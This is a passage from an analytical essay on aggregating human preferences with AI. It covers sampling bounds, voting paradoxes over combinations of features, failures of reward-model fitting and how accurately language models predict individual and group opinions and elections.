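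With m options, an error of ε and a probability of failure of δ, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to (m/ε²) × log(m/δ). It doesn't depend on the number of voters, so a country needs no more questions than a town. A variant finds an approximate Condorcet winner, an option that gets at least (1 − ε) times half the votes against at least a fraction 1 − ε of its rivals. This variant needs more questions as the permitted error shrinks. In both cases, changing at most a fraction ε of the comparisons that involve the approximate winner would make it the true winner.

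Lee, Goel and colleagues tested the method on data from Finland, where 308 people had ranked and rated ideas for reforming the law on off-road traffic. Extrapolating from the results, they estimate that 1,000 people could find the best of 100 ideas, with an error of 5%, by answering 19 questions each.

If the same trend held for the 1,048,576 worlds with 20 yes-or-no features, about 600 million questions would be enough, or one for every 13 people on Earth, compared with seven months of questions for everyone. But 50 features would require about 200 million questions per person. A 5% error also matters more with so many options, since thousands of quite different worlds could score within 5% of the best.

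Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, samples issues as well as people. In the simplest version, every issue is a yes-or-no question, and a policy C is a complete set of answers. A policy does well if its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen issue. Write A(C) for how often this happens in the whole population and Aₛ(C) for how often it happens in a sample of n answers. Qiu uses a standard result from machine learning, known as a generalisation bound, to show that

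P( |Aₛ(C) − A(C)| ≤ ε for every allowed policy C ) ≥ 1 − δ

provided that

n ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

A large enough sample will almost certainly show, to within ε, how well every allowed policy matches the population. Here c is a constant, and V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the policies are. It is the largest number of issues for which the allowed policies include every possible combination of answers. V is 20 if a policy must score worlds by adding up 20 weighted features, but 550 billion if it can answer each of the 550 billion comparisons between worlds independently. So nearly all of the reduction in sample size comes from restricting the policies, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the best restricted policy matches the population well.

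Qiu also shows that choosing the policy with the most support in the sample comes within 2ε of the best possible match. An AI can't rely on this guarantee to identify the majority when people are closely divided. If they are split 51% to 49% on every issue, a policy that always sided with the minority would match 49% of answers instead of 51%, which still meets the guarantee when ε is 1%.

The bound also assumes that the issues are sampled independently from one fixed distribution, and it measures success on that same distribution. This assumption fails for worlds unlike any in the sample. If one issue in a thousand involves a radically new kind of society, a policy could be wrong about all of those issues and its average match would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. An AI searching for the best possible world might spend much of its time comparing such societies. More samples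 from the familiar distribution would make the average more precise but give little protection against such errors.

### From car crashes to questions of value

Several researchers have proposed using predicted judgments for much broader questions. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed "simulated deliberative democracy" in the essay *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*. Small groups of people from varied backgrounds would discuss questions of value with help from an AI, and a language model would learn to imitate the discussions. The model would then simulate how such groups would discuss and decide new questions. Leike presented this as a step towards CEV. His system would predict what people would think after a discussion, while the food charity's system predicts what they would say straight away.

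Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want to produce a public record of "the will of humanity" for governments, companies and AI systems to follow. They picture it as a table with a row for every person and a column for every item that describes some aspect of a possible future, such as a wish, a moral principle or the design of a city. Each entry records how well the item fits that person's will. A whole world's score for one person is the sum of her entries, each multiplied by how well the world matches that item. If she gives cheap electricity 0.5 and wild landscape 0.8, a dam that matches these items at 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53, and a park that matches them at 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.77.

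Most of the table would have to be predicted. Konya and colleagues calculate that if every human added one item and then spent a year doing nothing but judging items, at ten seconds each, they would fill in 0.04% of it. An AI could extrapolate some of the rest. For example, someone who agrees that dogs are our friends and that nobody should harm a friend probably also thinks nobody should harm dogs. Konya and colleagues take no position on how to combine the rows into one decision, so even a complete table would leave open which world to choose.

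Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind had already built a narrower system in 2022. People wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model (a learned scoring function) predicted how each member would rate each draft, and the system chose the draft with the best combined score. People preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly based a statement on only some members' opinions, the excluded members were more likely to disagree with it, which suggests that the statements depended on what individuals had written.

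More recent systems also let the AI invent the options, which would help with possible worlds because there are too many to list. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) describes one such system, generative social choice, which uses a language model to predict from a person's survey answers how satisfied she would be with a given statement. The model also writes statements, aiming to make the r-th most satisfied member of a group as satisfied as possible. If r is 51 in a group of 100, the goal is to find the statement that a bare majority would like best. When Fish and co-authors (2025) tested the system on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

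Other projects train language models to act as individual voters. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe two of them. Gudiño-Rosero and co-authors used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election, and Jarrett and co-authors (2025) developed models that represent people in collective decisions. A later section covers how accurately such models predict people. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) considers AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and suggests combining the models' rankings with the Borda count, as the food charity's system does. However, the researchers assembled and ran the experimental systems themselves, and they state that they did not implement collective governance.

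### What a predicted vote lacks

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of a vote might not have the authority of the vote itself. Lazar and Manuali argue that democracy does more than find out what people want. Taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and meeting opponents can change people's minds. A procedure that everyone can see and understand also gives the losers a reason to accept the result. An AI that votes on a citizen's behalf gives her no practice in citizenship, and it keeps using the preferences she had when she was surveyed. They accept that the experiment is worth running but conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea".

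The argument about losers is strongest against systems in which a language model writes the winning statement, because nobody can fully inspect how the model produced it. The argument is weaker against the Borda count, since anyone can check the addition. Lazar and Manuali accept that ordinary social choice methods are transparent in this way. But a loser could still ask how the AI knew what millions of other people would have said. At the food charity, people could inspect their own models and reject them, and nearly everyone could follow how the system worked. One volunteer still wondered whether the others had put enough thought into their models. Her doubt would be much harder to answer if an AI had inferred billions of models from people's behaviour without asking those people to check them.

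Konya and colleagues set a standard for their own project that supports the objection. They say that only voluntary actions can reveal a person's will, and that she must understand how each action could affect the future. A vote in an election meets this standard. A visitor to Moral Machine who clicked through 13 dilemmas probably didn't think she was helping to program cars, and a predicted vote isn't an action at all.

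The best reply is that real votes on most of these questions will never take place. Nobody can vote on a million possible worlds, or on each of a hundred donations a day, so without a predicted vote a few officials, dispatchers or programmers would usually decide. Lazar and Manuali themselves note that politicians often represent their voters badly and that an AI could represent them more faithfully. Predicted votes may therefore make such decisions more democratic, even if they are a poor substitute for an election that could be held.

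This reply works well for small, repeated decisions that people can later reverse. It is weaker for the choice of a world, which may be permanent and is important enough to justify a real vote. The AI could use its predictions to find a promising world and then ask everyone whether they want it. That would take one question per person, and nobody would have to live in a world that a majority had rejected. But a majority yes would mean only that most voters preferred the proposal to staying as they were. They might have preferred many other worlds to both, and the AI would have decided which one to put on the ballot.

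## Judging whole worlds by their separate features

Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 possible worlds. If an AI knew what people thought of each of the 20 features, it could combine those opinions to judge any of these worlds, including ones nobody has considered. The models behind Moral Machine and the food charity already do this by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results.

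The shortcut is safest when people's preferences are separable. A person has separable preferences if her choice on each feature would be the same whatever the other features were. Someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with salmon doesn't have separable preferences. Lang and Xia (2016) argue in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* that assuming separability is often unrealistic. In 2012, for example, Californians voted on two separate propositions that would each have raised taxes to pay for education. A voter willing to pay one of the taxes but not both would have wanted to know the result of one vote before casting the other.

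Separable rankings are also a small share of all possible rankings. With two yes-or-no features, 8 of the 24 ways to rank the four worlds are separable. With three features the share is about 1%, and with four it is about one in 780,000. These figures measure how many possible rankings the assumption rules out. They don't measure how many people have separable preferences, because people don't choose their rankings at random.

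If everyone's preferences are separable, voting on each feature will find the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. If a world lacks the majority's choice on some feature, a majority would prefer the same world with that one feature changed, so the original can't be the Condorcet winner. Only the world with the majority's choice on every feature could win, and identifying it would take twenty questions per person.

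### How popular features can make an unpopular world

Without separability, the result can be very bad. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) describes three voters who choose YYN, YNY and NYY on three proposals (Y for yes, N for no). Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the outcome is YYY, which nobody voted for.

Whether this matters depends on what the voters think of YYY. Lang and Xia give an example from Lacy and Niou's *A Problem with Referendums* (2000) in which all three voters rank YYY last. Suppose a town could build a dam, a railway and a hospital. Each person would most like to have two of the three, and would rather have one than none. But building all three would bankrupt the town, so everyone would rather build nothing than build all three.

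| | Dam | Railway | Hospital | Rank of building all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's favourite | Yes | Yes | No | Last of 8 |
| Bill's favourite | Yes | No | Yes | Last of 8 |
| Cara's favourite | No | Yes | Yes | Last of 8 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

An AI that knew these nine answers perfectly would still build all three. The same answers fit a harmless case. Suppose Ann values the dam at 3, the railway at 2 and the hospital at −1, and the other two assign the same values to their own first, second and unwanted projects. Everyone's preferences are then separable, and building all three is everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner. The AI can't tell from the answers about separate features whether the town is choosing a good compromise or a disaster.

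Asking whether each project would usually be an improvement doesn't help, because all three people would say yes to all three projects. For each person, adding a project makes things better in three of the four possible situations, and worse only when the town already has the other two.

Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in 1990. Nobody had voted for the winning combination, but that is unsurprising with about 268 million possible combinations. The votes on three environmental bonds are better evidence. The winning combination approved two bonds and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, while 26% approved all three bonds and 25% rejected all three. The ballots don't show how people ranked the combinations they didn't choose, so the winner may still have been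 an acceptable compromise.

### When preferences are separable

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can be on the losing side of most votes. In this example, five people vote on three features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Bill | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Cara | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
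| Eve | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Suppose each person ranks worlds by how many features match her wishes. These preferences are separable, but Ann, Bill and Cara all prefer NNN to YYY, so a majority prefers the exact opposite of the world chosen by majority vote on each feature. Only YYY could have been the Condorcet winner, so there isn't one. Majority preferences between whole worlds therefore contradict one another, as a later section explains.

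Large majorities prevent Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half the voters are on the losing side of more than half the issues. For that to happen, more than a quarter of all individual votes must be cast for losing sides. The paradox therefore can't occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote, as Carl Wagner showed in 1983.

Even when preferences are separable, majority voting on each feature can choose a world that everyone likes less than another. Lang and Xia give an example from Özkal-Sanver and Sanver in which three people want YYY, YNN and NYN. The majorities choose YYN, so the first person loses on the third feature, the second person on the second, and the third person on the first. Each cares more about the feature she loses on than about the other two together, so all three would prefer NNY, the opposite of the outcome on every feature.

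A different voting rule for each feature wouldn't solve this. Lang and Xia report a proof by Benoît and Kornhauser that voting separately on three or more features always risks choosing a world that everyone likes less than another, unless one person decides everything.

In *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, Conitzer and Xia (2012) used the Borda count to measure how far the outcome can fall short of the best world. With separable preferences, the best world's Borda score can exceed the chosen world's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of worlds. For 20 features, that square root is 1,024. But if everyone ranks the features in the same order of importance, and each feature outweighs all the less important ones together, the factor is only about 1.5. Voting on the features in that order then always selects a Condorcet winner. People who disagree about values probably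 also disagree about which features matter most, so an AI couldn't count on them sharing an order of importance.

The discursive dilemma concerns judgments instead of preferences. Suppose three people agree that the town should build a dam only if it needs more power and the dam would be safe.

| | The town needs more power | The dam would be safe | The town should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
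| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Lang and Xia trace problems of this kind to logical links between the questions. In the bankrupt town, by contrast, all three projects can be built together, but how much people want each one depends on the others. Anscombe's paradox can arise without either kind of link, because it depends only on how the losing votes are spread among the voters.

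An AI would build the dam if it combined people's reasons, but not if it combined their conclusions. The same problem could produce a list of features that no world can combine. For example, majorities might favour lower taxes, more public spending and no new borrowing, even though each person's own plan is consistent.

### Fitting one scoring function to everyone

An AI could instead ask people to compare whole worlds and work out the value of each feature from their answers. The simplest scoring function is linear:

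r(y) = θ·φ(y)

This is the same weighted sum as in the food charity's models. Here φ(y) lists the numbers describing world y, and θ lists the weights. Developers often train language models with a similar function, in which y is a possible response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that φ(y) can then be the numbers a trained network uses to represent the response.

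To fit a single θ to everyone's comparisons, the usual method minimises a total penalty:

L(θ) = Σ n(x ≻ y) × ℓ(r(y) − r(x))

The sum covers every ordered pair of worlds, and n(x ≻ y) is the number of people who prefer x to y. The loss function ℓ sets a penalty for each of those people, and this penalty typically grows as y's score rises relative to x's. If ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^t), minimising the total gives the weights that make people's answers most probable under the Boltzmann formula. This is the standard way to train a reward model.

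Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this method can score y above x even when every person prefers x to y. Their result assumes that each person's ranking follows a linear function and that the learner sees how everyone compares every pair. It covers any ℓ that is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing, as long as some difference in scores gives a lower loss than a tie. The Boltzmann loss meets these conditions.

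For example, two-thirds of people might give income four times as much weight as landscape, while the other third weight the two equally.

| World | Income | Landscape | Score for two-thirds of people | Score for one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 6 | 1 | 25 | 7 | −0.54 |
| Small dam | 5 | 4 | 24 | 9 | −0.91 |
| Small dam with a footpath | 5.1 | 4.1 | 24.5 | 9.2 | −0.94 |
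| Park | 1 | 10 | 14 | 11 | −1.54 |

Everyone wants more income and more landscape, but the weights that minimise the Boltzmann loss are about −0.06 for income and −0.15 for landscape. The fitted scores match the majority preference on the five pairs that divide people. On the only pair where everyone agrees, the scores rank the small dam without a footpath above the option everyone prefers.

This happens because two weights have to fit six comparisons. When people split two to one, the loss is lowest if the scores differ by about 0.69, and a larger or smaller difference raises it. The five divisive pairs involve big differences in features, so they largely determine the weights. The footpath adds only 0.1 to each feature, so ranking that pair the wrong way gives a loss just 1.5% higher than scoring the two worlds equally.

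If each world had its own independent score, the method would respect unanimous preferences, because its ranking would match the Borda count, as a later section explains. But we couldn't use those scores to score a fifth world. To score new worlds, the function has to use the same weights for all of them, so changing the weights to fit one comparison better can make the function fit another worse. Halpern and colleagues point out that the restriction that lets the function generalise can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule.

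The theorem still matters even though billions of people will almost never be unanimous. If only 90% preferred the footpath, the data would favour it less strongly, and the fitted function would still rank that pair the wrong way.

A more flexible function doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree. They proved the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, provided their parameters are limited in size. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. More flexible functions need more elaborate counterexamples, but the one for polynomials of degree 10 needs only 112 worlds, and an AI would be comparing far more. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to the larger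 networks used in language models, but they haven't proved it.

### What the repairs cost

For the bankrupt town, the obvious fix is to ask people about combinations of features. Lang and Xia think people can rank every combination of up to four or five yes-or-no features, which means 16 or 32 worlds. Asking each person only for their favourite world is easier, but with ten features and 100 voters, every vote could go to a different world. A shortlist avoids both problems but gives a lot of power to whoever draws it up.

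A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records which other features affect a person's choice on each feature and what she would choose in each case. She therefore answers questions about combinations only where they affect her choice. With 20 separable features, she answers 20 questions. If each feature depends on two others, she answers 80, and if each depends on all the others, she answers about 10.5 million.

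In the town, a CP-net would show that everyone prefers any two of the projects to all three, so the AI wouldn't build all three. But a CP-net directly compares only worlds that differ in one feature. Each pair of projects beats every world that differs from it by one project, so three possible winners remain. To choose among them, the AI would have to ask more questions about whole worlds.

Deciding one feature at a time, and announcing each result before the next vote, needs only 20 questions per person, but it can let whoever sets the order choose the winner. Suppose the three people in the town vote for whichever option keeps their best remaining world possible. If they vote on the dam, then the railway, then the hospital, they get the dam and the railway. If they vote on the railway, then the hospital, then the dam, they get the railway and the hospital. If they vote on the hospital,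 then the dam, then the railway, they get the hospital and the dam.

Lacy and Niou found that sequential voting never selects a world that everyone ranks last, but it can select one that everyone ranks nearly last. Lang and Xia report a result by Xia and co-authors for voters who know one another's preferences and vote strategically. With 20 features and at least 801 such voters, the outcome can be a world that every voter ranks among the bottom 12 of 1,048,576.

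For the linear model, we could change the aggregation rule, for example by penalising the function only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair. Ge and colleagues proved that this gives the majority's ranking whenever there is one and a linear function can produce it. But they also proved that any linear rule that uses only the majority relation can violate a unanimous preference. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the proposal, because the majority relation is what the AI is trying to learn. Even if it knew every majority preference, it could lose information about unanimous agreement by fitting those preferences to a linear score.

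Ge and colleagues offer a rule that avoids this. It counts how many other worlds each world beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the remaining world with the most wins, provided that some linear function could produce the resulting ranking without violating a unanimous preference. This guarantees that the ranking respects unanimous preferences, and that it matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear function can produce it. But using the rule requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair of worlds, and which pairs are unanimous. The number of optimisation problems to solve grows with the square of the number of worlds, reaching about a trillion for 20 features. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these facts from a sample, which would make the guarantees approximate.

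Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual method but change the data. Suppose the comparisons cover every direction of difference between worlds equally, and all have the same length, meaning the same overall distance between the two lists of features. They prove that the fitted linear function then respects every unanimous preference, even about pairs that nobody compared, as long as at least two people have different priorities. Equalising the lengths is a simple calculation. Covering the directions equally may require reweighting the data or asking new questions, and they leave open how many new questions would be enough.

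This repair still doesn't guarantee the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should, because the whole ranking could then switch from one group's to the other's when a group's share rose from 49.9% to 50.1%. Many people would share that doubt, but it is an objection to majority rule itself. An AI meant to follow the majority would need a different repair.

The AI could fit a separate model to each person, as the food charity did, and count how many models score each of two worlds higher. If the models are accurate, this count always picks the world most people prefer, including when everyone agrees. Averaging everyone's weights also respects unanimous preferences, because a world that scores higher for each person scores higher on average. However, averaging can let a minority with strong preferences outweigh the majority.

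However, a linear model of each person can't represent the bankrupt town, because it assumes that each project is worth the same whatever else the town builds. Adding a weight for each pair of projects isn't enough either. If two projects are always better than one, the model has to score all three above none unless it also has a weight for the combination of all three. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a model with a weight for every feature, pair and group of three would have 1,350 weights per person. Moral Machine's visitors gave too few answers to estimate even 23 weights per person reliably.

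## How accurately AI predicts people's preferences

A large language model may need far fewer answers from each person than the statistical models behind Moral Machine and the food charity, because it has already learned how different people think from a huge amount of text. Researchers describe someone to the model and ask how that person would answer a question. They have checked its predictions against individual people's answers, the way whole populations split, and election results.

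### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated the tests two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used what each person had said to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The researchers left out questions that largely repeated something the model had already been given.

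| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| An open model with both, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

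Demographic facts barely improved on giving everyone the most common answer, but the interview added nine points. Most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript. (The food charity's learned models averaged about 83%, but they only had to predict one kind of two-way choice.)

The interviews didn't help Claude predict people's choices in the games, such as how much money to share with someone else. Its predictions were no closer than guessing the average choice in each game. Park and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to overestimate how much people would maximise their own earnings.

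Answers to entirely new questions may be harder to predict. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's earlier answers, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and an error of a tenth of the scale lowered the score by 0.1. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

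The twins' answers also poorly reflected the differences between people. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answer to a question was about as far from the true average as the average of ten real people's answers would be expected to be. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem distinguishing people on personality questionnaires, where many models got low average errors by staying close to what people in general would say.

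Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks. When Claude had only demographic facts about a person, 75% of its answers matched those of a model that knew nothing about her, and 61% matched her own. When Claude had her interview and survey, 64% matched the other model's answers and 73% matched hers. So a model can learn what is distinctive about someone, at least on questions close to the ones she has discussed.

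*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests something closer to a choice between worlds. Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of two presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. In 21 of 24 cases, language models predicted these choices better than a rule that assumed people would back their own side's candidate. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't help, but the models were right 65–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

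### Why mostly correct votes can give the wrong majority

Suppose 52% of people prefer world A, 48% prefer world B, and an AI predicts each person's choice correctly 80% of the time. It will assign 80% of A's supporters and 20% of B's supporters to A, so A's predicted share is 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 51.2%. The AI finds the right majority because its mistakes on the two sides nearly cancel.

If the AI is right about only 75% of A's supporters, A's predicted share falls to 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 48.6%. B then appears to win, even though the AI's overall accuracy has hardly changed.

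| Accuracy on A's supporters | Accuracy on B's supporters | Overall accuracy | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 50.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% |
| 75% | 80% | 77.4% | 48.6% |
| 88% | 94% | 90.9% | 48.6% |

An AI that predicts 60% of people's preferences correctly can identify the majority's choice when an AI that predicts 91% correctly gets it wrong. This can happen on close questions, where accuracy matters less than whether the errors favour one side.

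Modelling more people helps the AI find the majority only if its errors don't favour the minority enough to reverse the result. If 52% of people prefer world A, and the AI predicts each side's preferences with 80% accuracy and independent errors, it has a little over an 80% chance of identifying the majority among 1,000 people and about a 99.9% chance among 10,000. If its accuracy falls to 75% for A's supporters but stays at 80% for B's, its chance is about 14% among 1,000 people and less than one in 2,000 among 10,000. This happens because the AI misclassifies enough of A's supporters that B is expected to come out ahead, and a larger sample makes that outcome more likely.

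Errors can also be shared without always favouring the same side. For instance, the AI might misjudge how people in general feel about dams, and so get many of them wrong in the same direction. If the errors for any two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the predicted share among n people is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n),

where v is the variance for one person, or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. If r is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. But if r is just 0.01, the typical error in the predicted share never falls below 4 percentage points, however many people the AI models. That is more than three times A's predicted lead over the halfway mark.

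Real models make shared errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had reported voting for Biden or Trump in 2020. The model predicted 85% of their votes correctly and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 points. But it put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. A smaller open model, Llama, also exaggerated the gap between men and women, and both models did so for the 2012 and 2016 elections too.

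Claude predicted the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people, so taking a majority of the five predictions did not correct its mistakes. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the profiles, the largest gender error fell by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. When they instead told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest racial error in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

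An AI could correct for its error rates if it had measured them. In the example with 75% and 80% accuracy, it would calculate (0.486 − 0.2) / (0.75 − 0.2) = 0.52, the true share. But to measure those rates, it would have to ask a random sample of people what they prefer, which is already an opinion poll.

The predictions can make such a poll smaller, but only if they track individual differences well. At best, they cut the number of people needed by a proportion equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and real answers. In this example the correlation is about 0.55, so the poll needs up to 30% fewer people. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, it needs at most 4% fewer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that digital twins should be judged by whether they predict enough of the variation between people to justify their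 cost.

Simulating people's answers without polling real people can give false confidence. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) calculated ranges for the average answer to survey questions using only answers simulated by GPT-3.5, a much older model. The ranges should have contained the real average 85% of the time, but did so only 3% of the time.

### Predicting the split directly

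An AI could estimate what most people prefer by predicting how a population's answers divide, without predicting each person's answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model for the whole distribution of answers worked better than asking it to answer as one person at a time.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 datasets, which covered moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match reality, and scored each prediction as

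100 × (1 − error of the prediction / average error of guessing an even split).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing an even split averages zero. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the even split. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A prediction can score highly and still get the majority wrong. Suppose that guessing an even split is off by 20 percentage points on average in a dataset, and that 52% of people prefer A on one question. A prediction of 49% would score 85 even though it gets the majority wrong, while one of 70% would get it right but score only 10.

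Newer models do well on an easier version of the task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave models the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group, such as one age band, had answered. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3% of answers on average, and Claude Opus 5 misplaced 3.7%. Imam's own model, which his company sells, misplaced 4.7% in the same test. A baseline that assumed every group had answered like its country as a whole misplaced 5.6% on a larger set of such questions. The models' errors are small, but they were given the national result, which an AI looking for a majority would have to find.

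*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test, planned and registered in advance, that compared a model's predictions with people's real answers to 22 survey questions. The ranking of the questions by predicted average answer was fairly close to the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.71. But the full spread of predicted answers differed detectably from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions, and people's answers varied more than the predicted ones.

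### Forecasting elections

Elections record the choices of millions of people, but past elections are a weak test of a model's predictions because the results may be in the model's training data. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), for example, reports simulated vote shares for the 2021 Czech election that were about as accurate as late opinion polls, but it used models released years after the election.

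Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem. The researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive states and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict their votes five weeks before election day. Compared with preliminary results, the forecasts of the gap between the two parties were off by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses). Averages of real polls from the same day were off by 6.4 points. The simulated voters picked 9 of the 14 winners, one fewer than the polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in real polls doing better, but the difference it reports is modest.

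The simulated voters were 5.7 points too Republican on average. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave other simulated voters life stories, memories of events and, in some cases, news to read during the same election season. Their forecast for the House of Representatives had the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, while the average of real polls had them 8.7 points ahead. The two methods erred in opposite directions, so no standard adjustment would fix both.

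The Democratic lean may come partly from the invented details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open models to produce about a million simulated Americans. Some had only census facts such as age, sex, race and state, while others had jobs, hobbies and biographies written by a model. The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated voters moved, and in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election the Democrats won every state. An AI that has little evidence about most people, and fills in the rest from its own idea of what they are like, could misjudge their preferences in a similar way.

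Elections also show that a forecast with more accurate vote shares can still pick the wrong winner. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated South Koreans chose the right winner in all three presidential elections tested, although the vote shares were off by 7.5 points on average. In two general elections, the shares were off by 4.9 points, but the simulation got both winners wrong.

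### Whether better models will close the gap

There are good reasons to expect AI's predictions to improve. Hu and colleagues found that larger models generally predicted people better, and that models' prediction scores had a 0.94 correlation with their results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude with the interview and survey closed two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as people matched their own. The open model trained on other people's answers closed almost four-fifths of it.

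A more capable model isn't always better at predicting people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested twelve models and found that smaller ones often beat larger ones from the same family. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that moving to GPT-5 and giving it more information about people didn't reliably improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse.

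The likely reason is that developers train these models to give helpful, acceptable answers, which makes the simulated people too similar. Hu and colleagues found that this training improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, where precision matters most for identifying the majority.

If training is the cause, different training could fix the problem. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) adapted an open model, using survey answers, personal writing and the results of 63 social science experiments, to create Chiron. On 15 other experiments, three leading general models exaggerated how much the experimental conditions changed people's answers, and their errors were larger than the original open model's. Chiron's error was 82–94% smaller than the leading models'. It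 also predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time, compared with 39–42% for the leading models.

Some of the remaining error arises because people's answers vary from day to day, as the repeated questions about kidney patients showed, and no AI can predict a purely random change. An AI might still predict people's answers more accurately than the 79.5% rate at which their own answers matched over two weeks, depending on how their uncertainty is spread across questions. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to every yes-or-no question 88% of the time. Two of her answers to the same question would match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but an AI that always predicted her usual answer would be right 88% of the time. If she were instead completely sure about 59% of the questions and answered the rest at random, her answers would match 79.5% of the time and no AI could beat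 that figure.

Noise is a much weaker explanation for errors about large groups. Random wavering mostly cancels out among thousands of voters, so it can't account for a 10.6-point error about men. Errors like that come from the model, and a better model could remove them.

### Worlds nobody has lived in

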